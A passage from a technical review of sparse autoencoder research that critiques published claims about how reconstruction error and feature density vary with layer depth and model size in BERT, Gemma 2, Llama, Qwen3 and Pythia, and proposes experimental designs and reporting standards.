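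In Zaher and colleagues' test, the true alignment beat every shift, which gives $p = 1/26 = 0.038$ for the smaller model and $1/41 = 0.024$ for the larger one. These are the lowest values possible with that many layers. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the lowest possible value is 0.083, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

### A full design and a cheaper one

A thorough comparison could use three layers, two models from the same family, six sparsity levels, three widths and three seeds:

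$$3 \times 2 \times 6 \times 3 \times 3 = 324 \text{ dictionaries}$$

The six sparsity levels give an error curve for each layer, and the variation between seeds measures the noise around it. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, widths of about 16,400, 25,500 and 39,600 allow comparisons both at equal width and at an equal number of latents per dimension, but they span only a factor of 2.4.

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train a dictionary on 500 million tokens. At that rate, the full design would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, or 20 days on eight GPUs. With 4 billion tokens per dictionary, it would take about 31,000 GPU-hours.

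The smaller design keeps the layers, models and sparsity levels but uses one width. It uses one seed for each error curve and two more seeds at a single sparsity level, much as Korznikov and colleagues did. This requires $36 + 12 = 48$ dictionaries, or about 580 GPU-hours if each is trained on 500 million tokens. Running the rescaling, Gaussian and random-weight controls at two sparsity levels for every layer and model would add 36 dictionaries. The planted data need only small dictionaries.

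The lower-compute design doesn't rule out dictionary width as a confound. Zaher and colleagues found width exponents from 0.12 to 0.23 among three layers of Gemma 2 2B. If the layers with the lowest and highest exponents had equal error with 16,384 latents, one would have about 16% more error than the other with 65,536. This difference can't be seen at a single width, so the conclusion should include the width used. The design also relies on seed noise being similar at all sparsity levels.

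Even the full design covers only three layers. It can show that those layers differ, but a claim about depth in general requires many more layers and a test that accounts for the dependence between them.

### What a comparison must report

- The models, layers and sites, the text, and any tokens excluded from training or evaluation
- For each layer, the median and root-mean-square norm, and the shares of the mean and the largest principal component
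- The normalisation, the type of autoencoder, and every value of $\lambda$ or $k$
- The width, the total and unique training tokens, and the number of live latents with the test used to count them
- L0, FVU and delta LM loss for every dictionary, with a statement of which quantity the researcher held equal
- The number of seeds and the spread between them
- The same statistic for each control, including the controls that failed
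- For any trend with depth, the number of layers and the method used to allow for their dependence

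## Judging published claims that layers differ

Studies that compare layers mostly find that the middle of a network is harder to code sparsely than the beginning, but their results differ for the last layers. Three give enough detail to check. One, from 2023, covers small versions of BERT, and the other two, from 2026, cover Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

### A sparsity measure that still depends on the penalty

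Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, wanted a measure of active features that doesn't change with the scale of the activations. They used sparse coding, an older method that learns a dictionary but has no encoder. To code a vector, a greedy search picks the dictionary direction with the largest projection and sets its coefficient to that projection minus $\lambda/2$. It then subtracts the scaled direction from the vector and repeats until the next coefficient would not be positive. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, as in the earliest autoencoders.

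They tested four measures on artificial data. In the table, $\alpha$ stands for a vector's coefficients and $\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty$ for the largest of them.

| Measure | Formula | Result on artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | $\lVert\alpha\rVert_0$ | Too high, and unreliable on heavy-tailed noise |
| Final loss | $\mathcal{L}$ | Changes with scale, and unreliable on Gaussian noise |
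| Average coefficient norm | $\lVert\alpha\rVert_1 / \lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty$ | Accurate up to about 20 |
| Normalised loss | $\mathcal{L} / (\lambda \lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty)$ | Accurate up to about 20 |

The artificial vectors had 256 dimensions and 1,024 possible features. The strengths of the active features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Deng and colleagues took half the number of active features as the correct answer. A value of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features. Above that, the last two measures flattened out, so they would understate the difference between two dense layers.

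Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to four BERT models (Tiny, Mini, Small and Medium) running on sentences from Wikipedia. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Activations became less sparse with depth, then sparser again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that deeper layers detect more high-level features and that the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

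The normalised loss is independent of scale only if $\lambda$ grows with the activations. Suppose a layer's vectors become $c$ times longer while $\lambda$ stays the same. By the earlier rescaling result, the best coefficients are $c\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the best code for the original vector at a penalty of $\lambda/c$. Hence

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(cx;\lambda)}{\lambda\,\lVert c\alpha\rVert_\infty} = \frac{c^2\,\mathcal{L}(x;\lambda/c)}{c\,\lambda\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x;\lambda/c)}{(\lambda/c)\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty}$$

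Lengthening the vectors has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Deng and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ to about 10% of the largest coefficient and recalculating it until it settles, which would solve the problem. But they lacked the compute to do this for every layer. They learned each layer's dictionary with $\lambda = 0.1$, then computed the final coefficients with one smaller value per model, from 0.0027 for Tiny to 0.01 for Medium. They chose these values so that the codes explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer.

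This flaw probably matters less than it would for L0. In the earlier example of 200 perpendicular features with exponentially distributed strengths, multiplying the data by four raised L0 from 27 to 121, but it would raise the normalised loss only from 22 to 29. The 98% requirement narrows the range further, because every penalty that meets it gives a normalised loss between 32 and 34. BERT also normalises the vector at the end of each layer, so its length should not grow with depth as it does in GPT-2.

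Differences in explained variance are a bigger concern. The normalised loss is the average coefficient norm plus the squared error divided by $\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_\infty$, so when $\lambda$ is small, even a little error adds a lot. Suppose the same 200 features come with noise that no dictionary direction can fit, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The normalised loss is about 40 if the noise makes up 1% of the squared length, and about 47 if it makes up 2%. Explained variance differed between BERT's layers, so some of the apparent change in sparsity could be a change in how much noise was left over.

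The depth profile is also coarse, since BERT Tiny has two layers after the embedding, Mini and Small have four, and Medium has eight. The sparsity of the embedding layer is the least surprising part of the result, because a vector there depends on little more than the token and its position. A dictionary trained there can give each common token its own direction without finding any features that the model computed.

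### The peak in the middle layers

Zaher and colleagues measured all 844 residual-stream dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2, 312 for the 2B model and 532 for the 9B model. These cover all 68 layers of the two models. The error rises through the early layers, peaks at mid-depth, dips, then rises sharply in the final layers. This pattern holds in every band of L0 and on two sets of text.

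The comparison holds L0 and width fixed, so a difference in the effective sparsity penalty can't explain the peak. Random variation in training is an unlikely cause, because Lieberum and colleagues trained every dictionary separately and the results still change smoothly from one layer to the next.

The error measure needs more care because it can change which layer has the highest error. In the earlier table of three Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, layer 21, in the middle of the network, had the highest error of the three (28.2%) once Delisle and Tan excluded the first principal component. Its ordinary FVU was the lowest (18.1%), which seems inconsistent with the peak. Zaher and colleagues' trimmed average of each token's relative error is less sensitive to a few long vectors than an ordinary FVU is, and replacing it with the median barely changed their depth profile.

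Delisle and Tan's figures for the 2B model support the same conclusion. With about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 40, FVU was 22.6% at layer 6 and 24.5% at layer 12. Excluding the first component raised these to 23.8% and 30.5%, which widened the relative gap between the layers from 8% to 28%.

A shared mean could still distort the profile, because it isn't subtracted before this relative error is computed. If 20% of the variance were unexplained at each of two layers, the relative error would be 8% at a layer where the mean accounts for 60% of the squared length and 18% at one where it accounts for 10%. The paper doesn't report the error with the mean removed, so the mean remains a possible contributor, particularly to the rise at the end.

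The same peak appears in Llama 3.1 8B. Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on three of its 32 layers, using the same $k$ (32) and the same number of latents (32K) and training activations (1.28 billion). Explained variance was lowest at layer 15 (0.681), compared with 0.713 at layer 5 and 0.697 at layer 25. Layer 15 had 11% more unexplained variance than layer 5 and 5% more than layer 25.

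The difference between layers 5 and 15 looks larger when roughly converted into a number of active latents. At layer 15, Koriagin and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L0 of about 100, which left 23.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.0% for BatchTopK at $k = 32$. If both points lie on one power-law curve, layer 15 would need about 48 active latents to match layer 5's error with 32. The two types of autoencoder may not share a curve, so this estimate is only approximate.

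Koriagin and colleagues tested the three layers to check a result about training data, and they trained each configuration only once. If the layers' order were random, the middle one would come last a third of the time. Explained variance also varied with the text. At layer 15, with half the training budget, it was 0.680 on web text, 0.667 on mathematical text and 0.716 on Python code. That spread of 0.049 is wider than the 0.032 between the layers, so the layer comparison is informative only because all three layers processed the same kind of text.

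He et al. trained dictionaries on every layer of the same Llama model and seem to have found a different order. Explained variance for their L1 and TopK autoencoders was roughly 0.64–0.71 at layer 7, 0.68–0.73 at layer 15 and 0.68–0.76 at layer 23, which makes the early layer look hardest to reconstruct. Their formula doesn't subtract the mean, so later layers would look easier if the mean grew relative to the rest of the activation. They also used $k = 50$ and different text. The rise in the language model's loss was about 0.09–0.21 at layer 7, 0.16–0.28 at layer 15 and 0.30–0.54 at layer 23, which gives the opposite ranking, so which layer looks hardest depends on the metric.

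Counts of non-zero activations made without an autoencoder give some independent support for a peak before the end of the network. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined language models trained to have few non-zero activations. The first two layers were the least active, and the average number of non-zero activations had a pronounced hump across the first half of the network. The maximum within a layer was often more than ten times the layer's average. Because these models were trained to be sparse, the hump may partly reflect how that training divided activity between layers.

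### What high error at equal L0 can mean

Even if the middle layers do have more error at equal L0, that doesn't show that more features are active there, because at least three kinds of structure could produce the extra error.

Suppose a dictionary uses 64 latents per token and leaves 36% of the squared length unexplained. Different kinds of layer could produce this error. One might have 100 equally strong features active on every token, so that 36 of them go uncaptured. Another might have only 50 active at a time but far more features in total than the dictionary has latents, with the features that lack a latent accounting for 36% of the squared length.

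The third possibility is that the activations lie on curved surfaces. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. With one active latent per token and eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, the average squared error is 5.0% of the squared length. With 16 latents, it is 1.3%. Allowing two active latents removes the error, but then L0 is 2 for what is arguably a single feature.

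Changing the settings can help to distinguish these cases:

| Cause of the error | Effect of a higher L0 | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| More features active per token | Error falls substantially | Error falls little |
| More features in total | Error falls little | Error falls substantially |
| Curved surfaces | Error falls as latents cover the bends | Error falls, often slowly |

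Real layers probably combine all three, and density and curvature both respond to a higher L0. Zaher and colleagues studied the effect of width by fitting the law that Gao and colleagues had used for GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the dictionary width, $\alpha(k)$ is the rate at which error falls as the dictionary widens, and $B(k)$ is the error that remains however wide the dictionary gets. Most layers had only two widths in common, which is too few to estimate $B(k)$, so the comparison across all layers set it to zero.

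At $k = 50$, the exponent $\alpha$ starts high at the input, falls to a low point in the middle layers, rises to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the network, and falls again in the final layers. The value at five-sixths depth is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4.

#### The evidence for curvature

Zaher and colleagues argue that geometry explains this variation. They estimated each layer's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in $\alpha$ between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. A relationship fitted to the 2B model predicted the 9B model with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and the reverse prediction had an $R^2$ of 0.97.

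The stricter held-out test from the previous section is better evidence than a good fit. In that test, dimension and curvature together still had an $R^2$ of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model, while the best formula based on depth alone scored −0.29 and 0.18. The comparison somewhat favors the geometric model, which uses measurements from the held-out layers themselves, but it shows that the measurements contain information beyond a layer's position.

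To separate the two properties, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions. Each surface is a flat patch of 4 to 16 dimensions that a sum of cosine waves bends:

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot z + \phi_j)$$

The coordinates $z$ locate a point on the patch, $U$ places the patch in the larger space, and the amplitude $a$ sets how strongly the $m = 256$ waves bend it. The directions $v_j$, the frequencies $w_j$ and the phases $\phi_j$ are random. The amplitude $a$ was zero for 13 of the surfaces. TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ and widths from 256 to 4,096 were trained on every surface, all with the same stopping rule.

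| Property of the autoencoders | $R^2$, dimension alone | $R^2$, curvature alone | $R^2$, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

These results cover the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. To second order, a surface of $d$ dimensions bends into at most $d(d+1)/2$ further directions. So 32 latents can cover a six-dimensional surface and its bends, which need $6 + 21 = 27$ directions, but not a seven-dimensional one, which needs $7 + 28 = 35$. The error on the flat surfaces was below 0.002%.

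The experiment shows that curvature can raise the error at equal L0 and equal width. The evidence that it does so in Gemma 2 is weaker, because Zaher and colleagues had to estimate the curvature there. For each activation, they measured how much more of the variance fell outside a flat patch among the 200 nearest neighbours than among the 30 nearest. Exactly sparse, linear data could also score as curved on this test, because a larger neighbourhood includes tokens with other active features, whose directions lie outside the patch. Intrinsic dimension is similarly ambiguous, since in such data it equals the number of active features. The two estimates may therefore predict the error partly because they reflect feature density. The artificial surfaces can't rule this out, because the analysis there used each surface's true dimension and amplitude instead of estimates.

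At the three layers of the 2B model with enough dictionary widths, allowing a floor in the fit raised $\alpha$ from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40. The layers then differed mainly in the height of the floor, which was greater where dimension and curvature were greater. This is evidence against a shortage of latents being the only cause, because a wider dictionary would relieve the shortage.

Undertraining could also make the error appear to reach a floor. The widest Gemma 2 dictionaries had the fewest training tokens relative to the number they needed, so their errors may be too high, which would flatten the curve. Zaher and colleagues argue that the training schedule doesn't affect their comparison between layers. That is true only if undertraining raises the error similarly at every layer, but Gao and colleagues found that layers of GPT-2 small converged at different speeds.

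In principle, an infinitely wide dictionary could remove the error floor with only one active latent per vector, as the first section noted, although Zaher and colleagues suggest that some error would remain. In practice, halving the spacing between latents on a 15-dimensional surface takes $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times as many of them. Zaher and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that extra width removes this error only slowly at the sizes researchers can train, fits the evidence better. They also note that their evidence from real models covers only JumpReLU dictionaries on the residual streams of two models from one family.

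### Settings that look like findings

Several recent collections of dictionaries cover every layer but can't show how L0 varies with depth, because the researchers chose L0. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes dictionaries for all layers of seven Qwen models, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. The model card for one set of Gemma 3 dictionaries, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists target L0 ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. Comparing reconstruction error across layers at a fixed setting would be more informative.

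*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) trained one autoencoder on each layer of an eight-layer model, all with $k = 50$. The authors expected feature density to increase with depth, so they used wider dictionaries for later layers: 2,688 latents for layers 1 and 2, 3,584 for layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 for layers 6 to 8. Because $k$ is fixed, the mean firing rate must fall from 1.9% to 1.1% regardless of the model's activations. Wider dictionaries also tend to have less error, so the later layers would look easier to reconstruct than they would at equal width. These widths may suit the paper's purpose of finding interpretable latents, but they make the dictionaries unsuitable for testing whether density increases with depth.

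### Why the last layers disagree

In the last layers, BERT's activations become sparser again, while Gemma 2's error rises sharply. Koriagin and colleagues' results don't favour either pattern, because the deepest layer they studied, layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, is about 80% of the way through the model. At that depth, Gemma 2 also has less error than in the middle.

The training task might explain why BERT and Gemma 2 differ, but other models don't fit this explanation. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, so its last layers may return to representing individual words, much like its embeddings. Gemma 2 predicts the next token and may have to represent many possible continuations at once.

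Geneformer is a BERT-type model that learns to fill in masked genes in data from single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 4,608 latents and $k = 32$ on each of its 18 layers. Explained variance peaked at about 85% at layers 3 and 4, then generally declined to 76.8% at the last layer, with a brief recovery at layers 10 and 11. In GPT-2 small, which predicts the next token, Gao and colleagues instead found that the normalised error improved at the last two layers.

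| Study | Model | Training task | Held equal | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | BERT | Fill in masked words | Penalty | Sparser |
| *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge* | Geneformer | Fill in masked genes | L0 | More error |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Predict the next token | L0 | Less error |
| Zaher and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Predict the next token | L0 | More error |

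Each task appears with both outcomes, so the task can't be the whole explanation. The Geneformer result may also reflect too little training data, since each autoencoder was trained on only a million distinct activations. Koriagin and colleagues needed about 20 million for 16K latents, or roughly 1,200 per latent. At that rate, 4,608 latents would need between 5 and 6 million. If the later layers contain more rare features, too little data would raise error most in those layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found a pattern closer to BERT's in a model of patients' medical records. With $k = 16$, explained variance was close to 1 at the input, lowest at layer 6 of layers 0 to 9, and partly recovered towards the output. The pattern appeared in two hospital datasets.

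The matching rule may account for part of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues compared codes that explained at least 98% of the variance, whereas the Gemma 2 dictionaries typically leave 20% or more unexplained. If the last layers have a few strong features and little else, either kind of code should represent them easily. If they have many features of similar strength, a small dictionary code will leave a large error, but the normalised loss may barely reflect it because that loss can't rise much above its plateau. The matching rule can't explain the contrast between GPT-2 small and Gemma 2, though, because both comparisons held L0 equal.

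Differences in the shared mean could explain that contrast. If the mean accounts for less of the squared length in Gemma 2's final layers than in the layers just before, the relative error reported by Zaher et al. would rise even if the unexplained variance stayed the same. The final layer may also be unusual in itself. He et al. ran their Llama dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of the model and found significant deterioration only at layer 31, the last one.

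A direct test would train TopK autoencoders on every layer of BERT Medium, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with the same values of $k$ and the same number of latents per dimension. The researcher would train each autoencoder until its error stopped falling and subtract the mean before computing FVU. If Gemma 2's final rise disappeared, the likely cause would be the error formula or incomplete training. If the rise remained while the other two models still became easier to reconstruct towards the end, the difference would more probably lie in the models.

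## Judging published claims that model size matters

In most published comparisons, larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of active latents. This could be because larger models have more features, but it could also be because they have more dimensions, more layers and often activation vectors with larger norms. Few studies compare how many latents are active, because most researchers choose that number in advance.

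### What changes along with size

Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of two widths for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The narrower width is the same for both models, but the wider width differs.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{\text{model}}$ | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Narrow dictionary | 16,384 latents | 16,384 latents |
| Latents per dimension, narrow | 7.1 | 4.6 |
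| Wide dictionary | 65,536 latents | 131,072 latents |
| Latents per dimension, wide | 28 | 37 |

The 9B model has fewer latents per dimension in one comparison and more in the other. Its wide dictionaries are also further from convergence, because both widths had 8 billion training tokens.

A researcher can match the ratio of latents to dimensions by interpolating between the two widths. If the 9B model's error falls with width about as fast as Zaher and colleagues found in the 2B model, matching the 2B model's 7.1 latents per dimension lowers the 9B model's error by 5–10%. Any difference between the models smaller than this could depend entirely on how the researcher matched the widths.

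Layer numbers don't correspond between models either. McDougall and colleagues chose layers at fixed percentages of depth, so layer 12 is about 65% of the way through Gemma 3 270M but 25% of the way through the 12B model. Matching percentages is better, but it may not match the stage of processing. Five-sixths of the way through, a 12-layer model has two layers left and a 96-layer model has 16. If a model prepares its prediction over the last few layers, whatever its depth, these positions aren't equivalent.

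Activation norms can differ between models by more than $d_{\text{model}}$ alone would suggest. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports that the activation variance at the middle layer was 18 times as large in Pythia-410M as in Pythia-70M, although the larger model has only twice as many dimensions. A fixed sparsity penalty would be much weaker on the larger model, and would still be somewhat weaker if activations were scaled to a norm of $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$.

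### More latents for larger models

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on GPT-4 and a series of models that share its architecture and training set-up. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened. Differences in activation norms can't explain this, because every input vector had length 1.

The natural explanation is that larger models represent more features in total. The experiment can't show that more features are active at once, because L0 was 32 in every model. But a larger total doesn't by itself explain why the error fell more slowly.

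Suppose a small model's error at $k = 32$ is $0.10 + 2n^{-0.25}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width. If a larger model has four times as many features with the same relative frequencies, it might need four times as many latents to reach any given error, so its error would be $0.10 + 2(n/4)^{-0.25}$. If the larger model instead has more features active per token, 32 latents will leave more of them out however wide the dictionary is, which raises the constant term, say to 0.144.

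| Invented model | Latents needed for 25% error | Exponent from 16,384 to 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32,000 | 0.14 |
| Large, more features in total | 126,000 | 0.16 |
| Large, more features active per token | 126,000 | 0.12 |

Both large models need four times as many latents as the small one, but only the model with more active features has a worse exponent. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 has more active features. A longer tail of rare features or more strongly curved activations could also slow the improvement. If the fit included a separate constant term, a higher floor would not explain the worse exponent.

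The choice of layer is another possible cause. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through each GPT-4-family model because they wanted one with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. However, their appendix compares layers only in GPT-2 small, where the fall in error at the last two layers, described in the previous section, begins exactly five-sixths of the way through. If error starts to fall at a different relative depth in larger models, part of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of layer position. The exponent also varies by nearly a factor of two across three layers of a single model, Gemma 2 2B.

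Zaher and colleagues found much the same relationship between curvature and the exponent in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which suggests that model size adds little information about the exponent once a layer's geometry is known. But the result covers only two models, and it concerns how quickly the error falls, so the models could still differ in the size of the error or in feature density.

The GPT-4 experiment may understate the effect of size because its autoencoders used contexts of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. If larger models have more features that depend on long contexts, few of those features would appear in these data.

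*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar result for three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models. The larger ones have higher error at equal L0. All three learned to imitate the same larger model, and the paper conjectures that they learned the same concepts. If so, extra concepts can't explain the higher error. But the paper plots raw squared error, which also depends on activation scale, so the larger models' activations may not be harder to reconstruct relative to their scale.

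### The Qwen3 comparison

Koriagin and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on layers near the middle of three Qwen3 models. Each dictionary had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 1.28 billion activations. The best explained variance was 0.796 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 for Qwen3-8B, with the 4B model in between. The 8B model therefore had 26% more unexplained variance than the 1.7B model (25.7% compared with 20.4%).

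According to *Qwen-Scope*, $d_{\text{model}}$ is 2,048 in the 1.7B model and 4,096 in the 8B model. The same dictionary size therefore gives 16 latents per dimension in the 1.7B model and 8 in the 8B model. Both apparently use 32 active latents, so the number of active latents per dimension is also half as large in the 8B model.

Other results give a rough idea of how much these ratios matter. On Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, doubling the dictionary from 32K to 64K latents cut the unexplained variance by 7%. Doubling $k$ cuts it by about 10% according to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4. It cuts it by about 17% if the TopK and JumpReLU results for Llama lie on one power-law curve. Applying these percentages to Qwen3-8B gives the following estimates:

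| Dictionary for Qwen3-8B | Unexplained variance, $k = 32$ | Unexplained variance, $k = 64$ | Active latents needed to match the 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents (equal count) | 25.7% (measured) | 21–23% | 80–170 |
| 65,536 latents (equal ratio) | 24% | 20–22% | 60–90 |

The larger model is clearly harder to reconstruct when dictionary width and $k$ are the same for both models. When width and $k$ scale with $d_{\text{model}}$, its estimated error is about the same as the smaller model's 20.4%. At equal error, the larger model appears to be about two to five times as dense, depending on the dictionary width and how quickly the error falls as $k$ increases.

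Training the dictionaries to equal convergence would change these figures much less. On Llama, the last doubling of the training budget barely raised explained variance at these two widths. If Qwen3 behaves similarly, the extra training that the 65,536-latent dictionary needs for a fair comparison would probably lower its error by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

#### Why scale $k$ with the model?

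At equal $k$, a wider model can have a higher reconstruction error even if its activations contain no features. Suppose the activations are Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, and the dictionary has one latent for each coordinate direction and another for its opposite. With 32 active latents, the best reconstruction leaves 88% of the variance unexplained in 2,048 dimensions and 93% in 4,096. With 64 active latents, the error in 4,096 dimensions is also 88%. Real activations are only partly noise, so this effect would account for only part of the gap between the Qwen3 models.

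Scaling $k$ with $d_{\text{model}}$ can also be justified when the features are real. By the interference formula in the first section, a model with twice as many dimensions can have twice as many active features with the same interference, so it would be no more crowded. Claims about how many features are active should be tested by comparing L0 at equal error, and claims about crowding by comparing that L0 divided by $d_{\text{model}}$. Fixing $k/d_{\text{model}}$ in advance can't test either kind of claim, because it assumes how L0 changes with model size.

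#### Explanations that remain

The Qwen3 layers may not be equivalent. Koriagin and colleagues describe them only as comparable layers near the middle, and the models have 28 and 36 layers. In Llama, explained variance differed by 0.032 between layers 5 and 15, more than half of the 0.053 gap between the Qwen3 models. A mismatch of one or two layers would probably matter less, but each setting had only one training run, so the size of random variation is unknown.

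Tokens with extreme norms are a less likely cause. *Qwen-Scope* reports that they are especially common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. But Koriagin and colleagues scaled activations to unit norm, and their results suggest that they scaled each vector separately. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 99% of the variance at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B when such tokens kept their full length. An autoencoder that reconstructed this direction would explain far more than 74% of the variance.

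The two models may also really differ in the number of active features, the total number of features or the curvature of their activations. Distinguishing these possibilities would require error curves for both models at several dictionary widths.

### When explained variance and loss disagree

The two Pythia models in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* rank differently depending on the error measure. The author trained TopK dictionaries with 32 latents per dimension at three depths, with six values of $k$ from 8 to 256. At the middle layer, for every $k$, explained variance was higher for the larger model, but replacing the activations with their reconstruction also raised its prediction loss by a larger percentage than the smaller model's.

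| Middle layer, $k = 8$ | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 44 | 161 |
| Variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Rise in prediction loss | 66% | 77% |

The larger model has almost four times the squared error, but dividing by 18 times the variance makes this look small. Much of that variance lies in a single direction. The author reports the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variance is effectively spread over:

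$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. The ratio was 4.0 for the smaller model and 1.18 for the larger one. A value of 1.18 means the largest component holds about 92% of the variance. If the autoencoder reconstructs that component perfectly, about half of the remaining variance is unexplained. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives at most 39%. The larger model may therefore be harder to reconstruct outside its dominant direction, even though its overall explained variance is much higher.

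The prediction loss is weaker evidence. The score divides the rise in loss by each model's original loss, which is usually lower for larger models. If Pythia-410M's original loss is more than 14% below Pythia-70M's, the reconstruction at $k = 8$ adds fewer nats to Pythia-410M's loss than to Pythia-70M's, which reverses the ranking.

Undertraining is an even bigger problem. Each dictionary had only 10 million training tokens, and the larger model's dictionaries had twice as many latents. At the middle layer with $k = 32$, only 50% of the larger model's latents and 62% of the smaller model's were live. The author then retrained both dictionaries on 100 million tokens:

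| Middle layer, $k = 32$ | Rise in loss, 10 million tokens | Rise in loss, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 26.9% | 10.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 28.6% | 8.0% |

With more training, about 94% of latents were live in each dictionary, and the larger model had the smaller percentage rise. The original ranking at this $k$ therefore seems to have come at least partly from the training budget. It isn't clear whether the ranking at $k = 8$ would also reverse, because the author retrained only the smaller model's dictionary there.

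The agreement across all six values of $k$ is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because every comparison uses the same two models and similar text. In a separate sweep that added Pythia-160M, the confidence intervals for the loss score overlapped at every $k$, and the three models no longer ranked by size at $k = 32$ or above. Each setting had only one training seed, so the intervals don't include training noise. The late layers are also poorly matched, because only the one in Pythia-70M is its model's last layer.

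The log also includes estimates of how many active latents each model needs to keep the rise in loss below 15% or 10%. At the early and middle layers, the larger model needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many. This comparison suits a claim about density, apart from the problem with the baseline loss. But the larger model has twice as many dimensions, so it needed fewer active latents per dimension. Because training was short, even the higher absolute number is only tentative evidence to follow up in a larger study.

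### Few direct measurements of L0

The large dictionary releases of 2025 and 2026 can't show how L0 changes with model size, because their creators chose the L0 values. McDougall and colleagues plot firing rates across the five Gemma 3 sizes, but their L0 targets, widths and penalty on frequent latents largely determine the mean and the upper end of each distribution.

The dictionaries for the dense models in *Qwen-Scope* all have 16 latents per model dimension. This removes the difference in width ratio but not the difference in the ratio of $k$ to $d_{\text{model}}$, since 50 active latents equal 2.4% of $d_{\text{model}}$ in Qwen3-1.7B and 1.0% in Qwen3.5-27B.

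Some earlier studies let L0 or a related measure vary, but the sparsity penalty affected the result. In Anthropic's comparison of a one-layer and a four-layer model, the ratio between the models' L0 values halved under a heavier penalty. Deng and colleagues used a different penalty for each size of BERT, so the penalty could partly explain a trend in their sparsity measure across sizes.

Comparing ready-made dictionaries from different model families is even less reliable. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares one dictionary each for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and finds lower reconstruction error in larger models. The dictionaries' reported activation frequencies are about 0.00026%, 0.0039% and 0.03% respectively, so the larger models' dictionaries are much less sparse. The paper attributes their lower error to this.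 The dictionaries also come from different relative depths, two from the last layer of their models and one from about three-quarters of the way through.

The frequencies look doubtful. If each latent were active on 0.00026% of tokens, a dictionary would need about 385,000 latents to average even one active latent per token. The percentages may be in the wrong units.

Comparing two models in *Qwen-Scope* would help separate model size from $d_{\text{model}}$. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token. It has about 30 billion parameters, but its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's. Both models have dictionaries with 32K latents and $k = 50$, so the width, $k$ and both ratios match. If the larger model had higher FVU at the same relative depth and on the same text, the number of dimensions couldn't be the reason.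 The difference could still come from the larger model's architecture, its 48 layers or the training of its dictionaries. Estimating density would also require training more dictionaries at other values of $k$.
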